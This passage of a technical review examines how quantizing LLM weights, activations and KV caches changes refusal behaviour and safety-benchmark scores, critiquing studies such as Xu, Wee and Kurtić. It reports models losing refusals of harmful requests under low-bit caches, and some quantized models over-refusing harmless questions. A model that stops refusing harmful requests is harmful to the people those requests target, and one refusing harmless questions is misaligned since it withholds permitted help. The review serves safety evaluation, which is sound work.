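LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B scored higher on parts of ETHICS after weight quantization. The 16-bit LLaMA2-7B declined some questions that the W3 version answered. Quantizing the KV cache instead made the small models decline more questions and lowered their accuracy. Larger models declined few questions to begin with and just became less accurate as the number of bits fell.

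Li and colleagues attribute the difference to attention. They averaged the attention weights of all heads in layer 14 of LLaMA2-7B while it answered an ETHICS question. The W3 model attended more to the question than the 16-bit model did, and the KV3 model attended less. A model that attends less to the question would have less to base a judgement on, so it would give a vaguer answer or none.

The explanation is plausible but weakly supported. It rests on one layer of one model, and Li and colleagues did not restore the attention to check whether the answers came back. Declining to judge a moral dilemma is also different from refusing to help with a crime. If cache rounding makes a model lose track of the question, the model could evade a moral dilemma and still fail to refuse a harmful request, because it has to recognise the harm in order to refuse. The ETHICS result is therefore not evidence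 that a rounded cache makes a model safer.

Li and colleagues describe such changes in behaviour only for weight and KV-cache quantization. For W8A8 and W4A8 they report only accuracy, which doesn't show whether a model judged badly or declined to judge.

For AdvGLUE, the language tasks with misleading wording, the score is the relative drop in accuracy, 1 − (accuracy on altered text / accuracy on original text). These are averages over its five tasks, calculated from the results that Li and colleagues give for each task:

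| Setting | Drop, LLaMA2-7B | Drop, Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 6.2% | 15.6% |
| W8 | 8.4% | 15.6% |
| W8A8 | 3.7% | 11.8% |
| W4 | 4.6% | 16.2% |
| W4A8 | 1.9% | 12.3% |
| KV8 | 6.3% | 14.0% |
| KV4 | −1.1% | 10.7% |
| KV3 | 12.0% | 10.0% |

In both models, the drop was 3 to 5 points smaller with 8-bit activations added, but this apparent gain in robustness is probably noise. The benchmark has 738 items, about 150 per task, and the score is a ratio that swings widely when accuracy on the original text is low. In LLaMA2-70B with KV3, one task has a drop of −177%, meaning the model was 2.8 times as accurate on the misleading text as on the original. Li and colleagues report no clear connection between quantization and this kind of robustness.

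Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell as the number of bits fell, much as it did on ordinary language tasks. Li and colleagues took the lowest-perplexity option as the model's answer to each of the 817 multiple-choice questions, so the model could not refuse.

These three tests are the basis for their advice to use 8 bits in models below 7 billion parameters and to allow 4-bit weights or caches in larger ones. The advice has two weaknesses besides the lack of harmful requests:

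- The cutoff is a loss of accuracy of more than 2%. A model that stops declining gains accuracy on ETHICS, so it passes.
- Li and colleagues say that the unusual ETHICS behaviour appears only below 7 billion parameters, but their examples are LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B. The advice puts both models in the group that can use 4 bits.

### Adding 8-bit activations to 8-bit weights

Comparing W8A16 with W8A8 is the cleanest test of activation rounding in a realistic format. Kharinaev and colleagues list one earlier study built around that pair, *LLMCBench* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2024). It applied GPTQ, AWQ, SmoothQuant and OmniQuant to LLaMA2 and Llama-3 models and scored them on AdvGLUE and TruthfulQA with fixed rules. Neither benchmark includes harmful requests, so the study can't show whether activation rounding makes models refuse them less often.

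Three of the six earlier studies on the list specify a bit width for activations, and all three scored their models with multiple-choice questions or fixed rules. The studies that had people or judge models read the answers worked mainly with weight-only methods.

*Exploring the Trade-Offs* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) tests models from 1 to 405 billion parameters with GPTQ for weight-only quantization and with two W8A8 formats, SmoothQuant and FP8 (8-bit floating-point numbers). *Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death?* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2025) compares two W8A8 formats with W4A16 in Llama-3.1 models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, using more than 500,000 evaluations.

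Their results for Llama-3.1-8B include two tests with some relation to safety behaviour, TruthfulQA and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions.

| Format | TruthfulQA, Lee | IFEval, Lee | TruthfulQA, Kurtić | IFEval, Kurtić |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 54.0 | 50.1 | 54.5 | 77.8 |
| W8 (GPTQ) | 54.0 | 50.5 | – | – |
| W8A8, integer | 53.9 | 50.3 | 54.7 | 77.9 |
| W8A8, FP8 | 53.8 | 49.2 | 54.3 | 77.2 |
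| W4 (GPTQ) | 50.5 to 53.6 | 44.8 to 48.0 | 52.8 | 76.3 |

Rounding the activations as well as the weights lowered the scores by about a point at most. Rounding only the weights, to 4 bits, lowered them more in both studies. The two groups' 16-bit IFEval scores for the same model differ by 28 points, probably because the groups formatted the prompts differently. This gap is far larger than any effect of quantization.

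Kurtić and colleagues call FP8 essentially lossless. They rounded weights to the nearest FP8 value, with a separate scale for each output channel, and computed a scale for each token's activations as the model ran. This needs no calibration text, so harmful requests can't produce activations outside a range fixed in advance. For the integer format, they used GPTQ on the weights and scaled activations the same way. The integer format lowered accuracy by 1% to 3% per task on average. At 70 billion parameters, they also needed SmoothQuant to avoid a noticeable drop in accuracy.

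They did not test refusals. Their benchmarks cover school and expert knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, chat quality, code and long documents. They also did not quantize the KV cache, and they name this as an open question.

One of their measurements is still relevant to refusals. They gave the 16-bit and quantized models the same 500 chat prompts, always took the most likely next token, and compared the wording of the answers using ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE-L was 0.51 with FP8, 0.47 with 8-bit integers and 0.41 with 4-bit weights. A measure of similarity in meaning stayed between 0.94 and 0.96.

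A format that loses no accuracy still changes much of the wording, and Kaya's results suggest that one changed word early in an answer can turn a refusal into compliance or the reverse. W8A8 changed the wording less than W4A16 did. Kurtić and colleagues had no W8A16 version, so we can't tell from their data how much of the change under W8A8 came from quantizing the activations.

Quantization settings can affect accuracy more than the number format does. Lee and colleagues found that SmoothQuant at W8A8 lowered Llama-3.1-405B's average on a set of hard tests from 47.7 to 35.6, and its score on one of them, MMLU-Pro, from 60.0 to 18.2. Kurtić and colleagues attribute this loss to poorly tuned settings. Their integer W8A8 version of the same model averaged 47.9, against 48.7 at 16 bits.

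Weight-only quantization can fail in the same way. In Lee and colleagues' tests of Llama-3.1-70B, 8-bit GPTQ with unrounded activations lost 8.8 points on IFEval, while SmoothQuant at W8A8 lost 0.7. Comparing only these two versions would suggest that rounding the activations improved instruction following.

### Bias and toxicity with rounded activations

*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compares W8, W8A8, W4 and W4A8 on tests of stereotypes, fairness and toxic text. W8 and W8A8 mostly scored close to the original models. W4 had mixed effects, and W4A8 changed both fairness and toxicity significantly.

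The step from W4 to W4A8 suggests that rounding activations adds harm once the weights are coarse. The quantization method may explain part of the difference, though. SmoothQuant, which rounds activations, had a stronger effect than AWQ and GPTQ, but it also rescales the weights before rounding them. Toxicity tests also count offensive text, which a model can produce even when the prompt asks for nothing it should refuse.

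Al Hakim and colleagues compared weight-only GPTQ and AWQ with three methods that also round activations: FP8, SmoothQuant, and LLM.int8(), which keeps outliers at higher precision. They conclude that methods with dynamic scales were more stable in fairness and safety than methods with static scales. Their results also show that a broken model can get better fairness scores.

The study's CrowS-Pairs test presents pairs of sentences and records how often the model assigns the stereotyped one a higher probability, with 50 as the ideal score. Gemma-7B scored 60.9 at 16 bits, 62.3 with FP8, 61.5 with LLM.int8() and 43.6 with SmoothQuant. The SmoothQuant version is the fairest by the usual formula because its score is closest to 50, but it also gave invalid answers to 99.8% of the harmful requests in the same study. In Llama-3.1-8B, all three methods stayed within half a point of the original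 model's 65.1.

### What breaks at W4A4

At 4 bits, a single outlier can make most of a token's other activations round to zero. Besides the collapse on MT-Bench, Li and colleagues found that LLaMA2-70B correctly predicted the last word of a passage 79.0% of the time at 16 bits, 0.04% with plain W4A4 rounding and 38.1% with SmoothQuant.

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran every experiment in *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety* at W4A4. They tested plain rounding, GPTQ, four methods that rotate or rescale the activations first (DuQuant, QuaRot, SpinQuant and OSTQuant), and their own method, AAQ, which builds on OSTQuant. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B. The ability column averages eleven multiple-choice and similar tests.

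| Version | Perplexity | Ability | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training, 16 bits | 6.14 | 67.2 | 50.3 |
| Chat model, 16 bits | 7.23 | 68.0 | 62.6 |
| Plain rounding | 118.39 | 34.9 | 37.5 |
| GPTQ | 60.80 | 36.5 | 36.6 |
| DuQuant | 9.22 | 62.3 | 51.6 |
| QuaRot | 8.81 | 63.0 | 54.8 |
| SpinQuant | 8.57 | 64.6 | 54.9 |
| OSTQuant | 8.29 | 65.3 | 57.5 |
| AAQ | 8.41 | 65.5 | 60.1 |

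The GPTQ result suggests that the 4-bit activations caused the collapse. In Kurtić and colleagues' tests, the same model lost only about one point on average when GPTQ quantized its weights to 4 bits and the activations stayed at 16 bits. Here, with the activations also at 4 bits, perplexity rose more than eightfold.

SafetyBench has 11,435 multiple-choice questions in seven categories, such as mental health, illegal activities and privacy. A score of 37.5 is about what guessing gives, so it is not evidence that a model has kept some of its safety. LLaMA2-7B quantized with GPTQ at W4A4 still scored 35.7, even though its perplexity of 3,251 means it could no longer process text.

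The category scores support this. The broken versions of five models scored around 50% on offensiveness and bias, consistent with guessing between two options, and around 25% on mental health, illegal activities and privacy, consistent with guessing among four. Guessing would therefore score about 36% overall, so the effective scale for Llama-3.1-8B runs from about 36% to 62.6%. Plain rounding and GPTQ left the model at the bottom of this scale.

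### How Alignment-Aware Quantization works

Wee and colleagues observe that methods like OSTQuant choose their rotations and scalings only to keep the output close to the original. They argue that the chat model's safety depends on a few differences from the *pre-trained* model, the version before any chat or safety training, and that a general measure of closeness underweights these differences.

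AAQ leaves the weights frozen and tunes only the transformations that the software applies before rounding. For each position in a calibration text, it does the following:

1. Compute the next-token probabilities of the chat model (p_chat), the pre-trained model (p_pre) and the quantized model (p_quant).
2. List the 500 tokens that the chat model finds most likely. Call this list S_top.
3. List the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the chat model and the pre-trained model. Call this list S_diff.
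4. Rescale the probabilities within each list so that they add up to 1.
5. Adjust the transformations to lower the loss.

The loss is

loss = KL(p_chat ‖ p_quant) on S_top − α × KL(p_pre ‖ p_quant) on S_diff

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

KL is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. The left term pulls the quantized model towards the chat model, and the right term pushes it away from the pre-trained one. Wee and colleagues set α to 0.75 and calibrated on 128 samples of encyclopedia text. The tuning took about 26 minutes for LLaMA2-7B on one A100 processor, compared with 22 for OSTQuant, and does not slow the model down afterwards.

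To illustrate what the loss rewards, suppose that only two continuations are possible, refusing and complying, and that each appears in both lists. The chat model refuses with a probability of 0.8 and the pre-trained model with a probability of 0.3.

| Quantized model refuses with probability | KL from chat model | KL from pre-trained model | Loss at α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.534 | 0 | 0.534 |
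| 0.80 | 0 | 0.583 | −0.437 |
| 0.95 | 0.140 | 1.502 | −0.986 |

Going back to the pre-trained model's behaviour gives the worst loss, as intended, but a model that refuses more often than the chat model has a better loss than one that matches it exactly. Wee and colleagues claim in their appendix that a version of the loss with α = 1 and no lists is lowest at an exact match. The example contradicts that claim, because at α = 1 the exact match has a loss of −0.583 and the 0.95 model has −1.362. The loss falls without limit as the probability of complying approaches zero.

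In one of Wee and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity rose to 69,031 when they used α = 1 without the lists S_top and S_diff, but stayed at 8.43 with them. The transformations cancel out in exact arithmetic, so they can change the model's output only through rounding error, which normally limits how far AAQ can overshoot. Still, a loss that rewards extra refusals could make a model refuse harmless requests, and Wee and colleagues did not test for this.

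The calibration text is another weak point. Encyclopedia text has no requests to refuse, so S_diff contains the tokens on which chat training changed the prediction of ordinary prose. Wee and colleagues consider it an advantage that AAQ needs no safety data, but this means AAQ can protect refusals only as a side effect of preserving other changes from the same training.

### How much AAQ protects

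On Llama-3.1-8B, chat and safety training had raised the SafetyBench score by 12.3 points. Quantizing the model with QuaRot lowered the score by 7.8 points, compared with 5.1 for OSTQuant and 2.5 for AAQ. AAQ's lead over OSTQuant is larger than sampling error on thousands of questions, but it is less impressive for three reasons.

Wee and colleagues chose α and the list length in experiments on the same model and benchmark as the main result. The score in those experiments rose and fell by about a point with no clear pattern. It was 58.7 at α = 0.2, 58.1 at 0.5, 60.1 at 0.75 and 59.0 at 1. Picking the setting with the highest score would make the result look somewhat better than it is. On the other four models, where they made no such choice, AAQ beat OSTQuant by less than one point.

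The gain on Llama-3.1-8B also came largely from one category, privacy and property, where AAQ scored 8.4 points higher than OSTQuant. It scored 2.8 points higher on illegal activities and 1.2 points higher on offensiveness. These scores don't support Wee and colleagues' statement that the gains were most pronounced in offensiveness and illegal activities, which safety training targets directly.

The main problem is that SafetyBench measures whether a model can pick the safe option from a list. Kharinaev and colleagues' results suggest that this is an unreliable proxy for safe answers, although Wee and colleagues call it reliable. Removing the refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B left its average score unchanged and raised its score on illegal activities from 46.4 to 70.5. In Wee and colleagues' data, the pre-trained Llama-3.1-8B also outscored the chat model on offensiveness, 69.4 to 56.8.

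The most relevant result in Wee and colleagues' paper is a refusal test on a single model, Qwen2-7B. They plotted the model's attack success rate on AdvBench against its SafetyBench score for each method, and AAQ had the best combination of the two.

They also did not test any version with quantized weights and 16-bit activations, which they leave to future work. The comparison would have been simple, because W4 and W4A4 take the same memory for weights. Kharinaev and colleagues' SafetyBench test of Llama-3.1-8B with only the weights quantized to 4 bits is a rough substitute. The score was 73.9 before quantization, 72.5 with AWQ, 74.6 with QUIK and 63.3 with QuIP#.

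| Llama-3.1-8B | Change in SafetyBench score |
|---|---|
| W4, AWQ | −1.4 |
| W4, QUIK | +0.7 |
| W4, QuIP# | −10.6 |
| W4A4, QuaRot | −7.8 |
| W4A4, OSTQuant | −5.1 |
| W4A4, AAQ | −2.5 |

The better weight-only methods lost less than any W4A4 method, which suggests that rounding the activations to 4 bits lowers scores even after rotation. The comparison is rough because the two groups ran the benchmark differently, as the 11-point gap between their 16-bit scores shows. QuIP# also did worse with 4-bit weights alone than QuaRot did at W4A4. In addition, OSTQuant transforms the keys and values, and Wee and colleagues don't specify whether their W4A4 versions store a rounded cache.

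### Why activation-only rounding looked worse

These results are hard to reconcile with the W16A8 experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, in which Zhang and colleagues quantized only the activations and ASR rose to about 42%. If 8-bit activations alone do that much damage, W8A8 should be at least as harmful, yet Kurtić and colleagues found that it barely degraded the same model.

The way the software sets the scales is probably part of the answer. Li and colleagues measured the perplexity of LLaMA2 models at W4A8 with dynamic scales and with static scales. They also tested static scales everywhere except at the down projection, the matrix at the end of each feed-forward block, whose activations have by far the strongest outliers. The table shows the increase in perplexity over the 16-bit model, calculated from their figures.

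| Model | Dynamic | Static | Static, except down projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | +6.8% | +248% | +7.9% |
| LLaMA2-13B | +3.6% | +18% | +3.4% |
| LLaMA2-70B | +5.2% | +146% | +5.7% |

With dynamic scales, perplexity rose by 4% to 7%, even though the weights were also quantized to 4 bits. With static scales, it rose by 18% in the 13B model and more than tripled in the 7B model, and almost all of the extra increase came from one matrix per layer.

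In Zhang and colleagues' W16A8 experiment, perplexity rose by 19% with SmoothQuant, even though the weights were at full precision. This was about three to five times the rise that Li and colleagues saw with dynamic scales, and close to their static result for the 13B model. Static scales at the down projection are therefore a likely cause of the large errors, but Zhang and colleagues did not report which kind of scales they used, and the two studies used different models and test texts.

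Their 4-bit result looks odd for the same reason. With SmoothQuant, Llama-3.1-8B still had a perplexity of 10.35 at W16A4, whereas the LLaMA2 models could barely answer at W4A4. Quantizing weights to 4 bits does little harm alone, so it can't account for the gap. This adds to the doubt about whether the setting labelled W16A4 really used 4-bit activations.

The number of values that share a scale also matters. Kurtić and colleagues gave each token its own scale, so an outlier in one token couldn't make the rounding coarser for other tokens. It would still make the rounding coarser for the ordinary channels in its own token. FP8 helps those channels because it uses narrower steps for small numbers, which may be why it needed no tuning even in the largest models.

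The tests also differ, and better scales don't change that. A model can lose its refusals while still predicting text normally, as Llama-2-7B did when Zhang and colleagues added random noise to its activations. The benchmarks that Kurtić and colleagues ran would hardly show such a loss. Their finding makes large activation errors unlikely at W8A8 with dynamic scales, and smaller errors should flip fewer refusals, but it can't replace a count of refusals.

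Al Hakim and colleagues counted unsafe answers from models with quantized weights and activations. With SmoothQuant, the count for Llama-3.1-8B in English rose by less than the variation between runs, while Gemma-7B broke down completely. Quantizing both can therefore leave a model about as safe as before, at least in English. The cleanest way to test whether it usually does would be to run W8 and W8A8 versions with identical weights on the same harmful requests and count the refusals each version loses.

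## Experiments that quantize the KV cache to 8 bits or fewer

A model with 8-bit weights and activations (W8A8) can keep its KV cache at 16 bits, so W8A8 tests don't show whether quantizing the cache is safe. Xu and colleagues ran the largest test of refusals with only the cache quantized. At 8 bits, their eleven chat models kept at least 96.8% of their refusals of AdvBench requests. At 4 bits they lost between 0% and 90.3%, and at 2 bits most models lost the great majority. However, nearly all of the large losses came with a collapse in the model's ability to predict text, so few are cases of a working model that stopped refusing.

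### How the experiments worked

The eleven models had between 3.8 and 72 billion parameters, and their weights stayed at 16 bits. The software rounded each key and value and immediately converted it back to 16 bits, which reproduces the error of a quantized cache without saving memory. In the main tests, each token had its own scale and zero-point in every layer.

To check the simulation, Xu and colleagues stored Qwen-2.5-7B's cache as real integers on an AMD processor. The 16-bit model refused all 19 harmful requests. With an 8-bit cache, it refused 18 and complied with one, which it had also complied with in the simulation. With a 4-bit cache, it refused none.

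The 1,894 prompts came from five sets:

- AdvBench (520 requests) and HarmBench (320)
- XSTest (450), which has 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones and 200 harmful questions
- IFEval (541), the test of explicit instructions
- 63 prompts that Xu and colleagues wrote themselves, made up of direct harmful requests, requests for private data and jailbreaks

Each model received the prompts in its own chat format with no system prompt and always output the most likely next token. WildGuard labelled every answer as a refusal or compliance. Llama Guard 3's labels matched WildGuard's on 93.0% of a sample of 200 answers. Two people labelled another 200 answers from four models, without knowing which model or cache had produced them, and agreed on 95.0%.

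Xu and colleagues also published flip rates based on human labels, including 90.5% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 1.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, both at KV4. These can't be direct counts, because a rate of 1.0% requires about 100 refused requests, each with a 16-bit answer and a quantized one, which would use up all 200 labeled answers and leave none for the other three models. The paper doesn't explain how it derived these rates from the sample, so the 90.5% adds little to WildGuard's 90.3%.

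### Flip rates and perplexity

The table gives the share of each model's AdvBench refusals that flipped. The perplexity columns divide the rounded model's perplexity by the 16-bit model's.

| Model | Flips, KV8 | Flips, KV4 | Perplexity, KV4 | Flips, KV3 | Perplexity, KV3 | Flips, KV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 90.3% | × 6,900 | 80.6% | × 10,700 | 80.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.7% | 15.2% | × 1.03 | 17.1% | × 1.35 | 80.2% |
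| Mixtral-8x7B | 3.2% | 10.6% | × 1.10 | 11.4% | × 2.6 | 93.1% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 1.3% | 5.4% | × 1.03 | 20.1% | × 1.26 | 83.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.6% | 4.8% | × 1.19 | 43.7% | × 4.9 | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.0% | 3.7% | × 1.09 | 51.6% | × 9.1 | 85.5% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.0% | 1.8% | × 1.03 | 2.4% | × 2.4 | 87.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2% | 0.8% | × 1.12 | 1.7% | × 4.8 | 58.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 0.2% | × 1.02 | 0.8% | × 1.5 | 91.8% |
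| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.2% | × 1.10 | 1.2% | × 3.6 | 98.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.0% | 0.0% | × 1.02 | 1.2% | × 1.2 | 50.0% |

Xu and colleagues write that, for most models, perplexity stayed near baseline at bit widths where refusals had already collapsed, but their numbers support this only for the milder losses of refusals. Every flip rate above 21% came with a perplexity almost five times baseline or higher. At KV2, every model's perplexity was at least 9.9 times baseline.

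The best candidates for silent failure are Mistral-7B and Mixtral at KV4 and Yi-1.5-9B at KV3. New refusals offset most of the lost refusals in Mistral and all of them in Mixtral. Mixtral refused 72.7% of the requests both before and after quantization, so about 40 refusals flipped to compliance and about 40 answers flipped to refusals.

With a 3-bit KV cache (KV3), Yi-1.5-9B's refusal rate fell from 91.9% to 74.6%, a net loss of 90 refusals out of 478. It refused 2.0% of XSTest's harmless questions both before and after, and its perplexity rose by 26%. This is the clearest case in the data of a model that still works but loses many refusals without gaining them elsewhere. However, the effect required 3 bits, a more aggressive setting than most engineers would choose, and a 26% rise in perplexity is noticeable.

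Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite problem at KV3. Only 1.7% of its refusals flipped, and it refused slightly more AdvBench requests than before quantization. Xu and colleagues describe this as resisting the collapse. But its perplexity was nearly five times normal, and it refused 30.4% of XSTest's harmless questions, up from 7.6%. Some of the outputs counted as refusals may be garbled text.

At KV4, ten of the eleven models had higher flip rates on HarmBench than on AdvBench. Llama-3.1-8B lost 5.3% of its HarmBench refusals and Mistral-7B lost 20.2%. Even at KV8, Mixtral lost 10.0% (12 of 120). The 16-bit models refused far fewer HarmBench requests than AdvBench requests, so a larger share of their HarmBench refusals was probably borderline.

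The flip rates also vary from one run to another. Four of the paper's experiments report different AdvBench flip rates for Mistral-Small-24B at KV2, ranging from 41.6% to 50.0%. Xu and colleagues call their results deterministic because three random seeds gave identical outputs, but a seed has no effect on a model that always picks the most likely token. When they sampled from four models at a temperature of 0.6, the average flip rate changed by less than 5 percentage points.

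### Longer conversations and the comparison with weights

Cache quantization saves a useful amount of memory only when the cache holds many tokens, so flip rates on short requests may not be the relevant ones. Xu and colleagues tested longer contexts by putting 512 to 8,192 tokens of encyclopedia text before 100 AdvBench requests. At KV4, Qwen-2.5-7B flipped on 91% to 100% of its refusals across these lengths. Mistral-7B flipped on 1.5% to 13.8%, with no steady trend as length increased.

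That is mildly reassuring for Mistral, although each length had only about 63 refusals. At 8,192 tokens, KV4 would save about 0.8 GB in Llama-3.1-8B, a tenth of what W8 saves. No one has published refusal tests at about 82,000 tokens, where the two would save the same amount.

Xu and colleagues also ran 12 scripted conversations in which a friendly opening led up to a harmful request. At KV4, Qwen lost six of its eight refusals, while Mistral kept all six of its own.

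Results for two of the models can be roughly compared with Kharinaev and colleagues' tests of 4-bit weights, which used different prompts and judges. KV4 raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate by 1.3 points on AdvBench and lowered it by 0.3 points on HarmBench, while 4-bit weights changed the model's share of safe answers by between +0.2 and −8.7 points, depending on the method. KV4 lowered Mistral-7B's refusal rate by 1.2 points on AdvBench and 2.2 points on HarmBench, while 4-bit weights lowered its share of safe answers by 1.7 to 8.4 points. These results don't suggest that a 4-bit cache is worse than 4-bit weights in either model.

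### Whether Qwen-2.5-7B stopped refusing or stopped working

Qwen-2.5-7B has the most dramatic result at KV4, but that result is the weakest evidence about refusals. The last column of this table counts flips among 18 direct harmful requests that the 16-bit model refused.

| Cache | Perplexity | IFEval prompts passed | Refusals flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 6.52 | 69.5% | – |
| KV8 | 6.90 | 59.9% | 0 of 18 |
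| KV6 | 1,803 | 16.8% | 5 of 18 |
| KV4 | 44,985 | 16.6% | 15 of 18 |

Xu and colleagues describe the change at KV6 as a 1,803-fold rise in perplexity, but 1,803 is the perplexity itself, and the rise is about 277-fold. The model had still broken down completely, yet it kept 13 of its 18 refusals. Its ability to follow instructions had already degraded at KV8, where it failed 23% of the IFEval prompts it had passed at 16 bits but lost only 0.2% of its AdvBench refusals. In this model, refusals were among the last behaviors to degrade, and an ordinary quality check would have caught the problem first.

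The XSTest results support the same conclusion. At KV4, WildGuard labelled 97.2% of Qwen's answers to harmless questions as refusals, up from 4.8%, but only 10.0% of its answers to the harmful instructions in AdvBench. A sensible refusal policy would not produce both results. The answers were probably gibberish, with labels that depended on the wording of the request.

However, the human labellers had to count garbled text as a refusal, so if their labels for Qwen really matched WildGuard's, many of the flipped answers must have contained usable help. That is hard to reconcile with a perplexity of 45,000. Reading the flipped answers would show whether they were usable or garbled.

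Xu and colleagues also tested whether the failure would show up in *speculative decoding*, where a small model proposes several tokens at a time and the large model accepts or rejects them. With Qwen-2.5-7B as the large model, a 4-bit cache cut refusals on AdvBench from 87.5% to zero. The share of accepted tokens fell from 38.8% to 23.5%, and speed fell from 25.3 to 17.0 tokens per second. Xu and colleagues consider these values too plausible to alert an operator, but one who knew the normal speed would surely notice it had dropped by a third. At KV3, though, both measures were close to normal or better while the refusal rate was still zero.

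### Which layers are sensitive

To find which layers cause the damage, Xu and colleagues rounded the keys and values of one layer at a time to 3 bits and left the other layers at 16 bits. This *layer scan* used a single scale for the whole tensor, which is harsher than the per-token scales in the main tests and makes sensitive layers easier to identify.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, rounding the first layer (layer 0) flipped 82.9% of AdvBench refusals, and rounding the last layer flipped 56.3%. No other layer exceeded 1.6%. In Mistral-7B, 11 of the 32 layers each exceeded 10%, with a peak of 22.3% at layer 3. Llama-3.1-8B peaked at 3.1%, also at layer 3.

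The scan's results depend partly on the choice of scale. When Xu and colleagues repeated it with one scale per token, the last layer of Qwen flipped nothing, while the first flipped 96.9%. A very large value at a single token, like the massive activations that appear at the start of a text, could explain this difference, because a shared scale would spread its effect to every token.

The critical layers aren't always early. On the 63 prompts that Xu and colleagues wrote, the peak was at layer 12 in Phi-3.5-mini, 14 in Mistral-Small-24B and 31 in Yi-1.5-9B. Zhang and colleagues found the most sensitive layers near the start in all ten of their models, but they added noise to feed-forward activations, not to the cache.

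Xu and colleagues describe Yi-1.5-9B's refusals as spread over 33 of its 48 layers, because rounding any one of those layers flipped more than 10% of refusals. The model refused only 34 prompts in this test, so four flips were enough to pass the threshold, and a few borderline prompts that flip after any change would produce the same result. On AdvBench, with 478 refusals, rounding a single layer never flipped more than 5.9%.

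They also rounded several layers at once. In Qwen, rounding layer 0 alone flipped 68.8% of refusals on these prompts, and rounding all 28 layers flipped 83.3%. In Mistral-7B, rounding the first four layers flipped 81.6%, but rounding all 32 flipped only 60.5%. Rounding more of a model can't plausibly make it safer, so either the errors partly cancel or the model's output degrades enough that WildGuard classifies some answers as refusals.

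The two models also differ in where their flipped answers diverge from the 16-bit answers. At KV4, all 465 of Qwen's flipped answers diverged at the first token. Of Mistral's 50, four diverged at the first token, 37 at tokens 2 to 10, and nine later. Mistral's pattern fits Kaya's account of how weight rounding flips borderline answers.

### Keys against values

Xu and colleagues rounded only the keys, only the values, or both. These are the numbers of AdvBench refusals that flipped at 4 bits:

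| Model | Refusals at 16 bits | Keys only | Values only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 515 | 475 | 3 | 465 |
| Mistral-7B | 328 | 38 | 29 | 50 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 376 | 41 | 29 | 47 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 478 | 23 | 9 | 26 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 504 | 11 | 17 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 488 | 18 | 5 | 18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 484 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 515 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 510 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

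They conclude that keys account for 76% to 102% of the damage in eight of the nine models. Each percentage is the number of flips from quantizing keys alone divided by the number from quantizing both keys and values. Three of the eight models had four flips or fewer. Mistral-Small-24B had no flips with both quantized, so its percentage is undefined.

In Mistral-7B, quantizing only the keys caused 76% as many flips as quantizing both keys and values, and quantizing only the values caused 58% as many, so these percentages aren't shares of a total. Quantizing keys does clearly more harm than quantizing values in Qwen, DeepSeek and Yi. In Mistral and Mixtral, quantizing values does nearly as much harm, and in Phi it does more.

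At 3 bits, rounding only the keys of Llama-3.1-8B flipped 18 refusals, while rounding both keys and values flipped 8. Xu and colleagues examined 16 requests that flipped only when the values were not rounded. With only the keys rounded, the answers to these requests averaged 1,137 characters and had a perplexity of 2.7 under the 16-bit model. With both rounded, they averaged 76 characters and had a perplexity of 15.2. A short refusal should be highly predictable to a model that refused the same request at 16 bits, so these answers were probably garbled fragments that WildGuard misclassified as refusals. A low flip rate therefore does not show that a damaged model is safe.

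Accuracy results also support giving keys more bits than values. *More for Keys, Less for Values* (Hariri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared two caches of equal size on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model solved 75.2% of the problems with 4-bit keys and 2-bit values, but 54.7% with 2-bit keys and 4-bit values.

Their explanation is that keys hold larger numbers than values. They approximate the expected squared error of a matrix M stored in b bits as

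expected squared error ∝ ‖M‖² × 2^(−2b)

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries. In Llama-3.1-8B, Hariri and colleagues measured these mean squared errors on MMLU questions:

| Bits | Keys | Values |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.003 | 0.187 |
| 3 | 1.082 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 0.235 | 0.006 |

When six bits are split between a key number and a value number, the key and value errors add up to 0.42 for 4-bit keys with 2-bit values, 1.11 for 3 bits each, and 6.01 for 2-bit keys with 4-bit values. Using 4-bit keys with 2-bit values therefore gives less than half the error of using 3 bits for each, with the same memory.

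The sum treats errors in keys and values as equally harmful, although attention uses keys and values differently. Hariri and colleagues also leave out attention when they argue that errors grow from layer to layer, because they model each layer as a plain matrix multiplication. Their accuracy result doesn't depend on this argument, but they didn't test refusals. Xu and colleagues didn't test unequal bit widths, such as 4-bit keys with 2-bit values.

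Xu and colleagues suggest keeping keys at 16 bits and rounding only the values to 4 bits in models like Qwen and Llama. Using this scheme for the whole cache would average 10 bits per number. An 8-bit cache (KV8) is smaller and flipped 0.2% of refusals in both models, so the suggestion makes sense only for a few sensitive layers.

### Per-channel reduction as a diagnostic

The *per-channel reduction* (PCR) is Xu and colleagues' tool for choosing a repair. They take the most sensitive layer from the scan, round it to 3 bits with one scale per tensor and then with one scale per channel, and calculate

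PCR = 1 − (flip rate with one scale per channel) / (flip rate with one scale per tensor)

A PCR of 100% means finer scales remove all the flips. In theory, a high PCR means refusal depends on narrow channels. The flip counts below come from the 63 prompts, and the last column shows the same measurement on AdvBench.

| Model | Flips, per tensor | Flips, per channel | PCR | PCR on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
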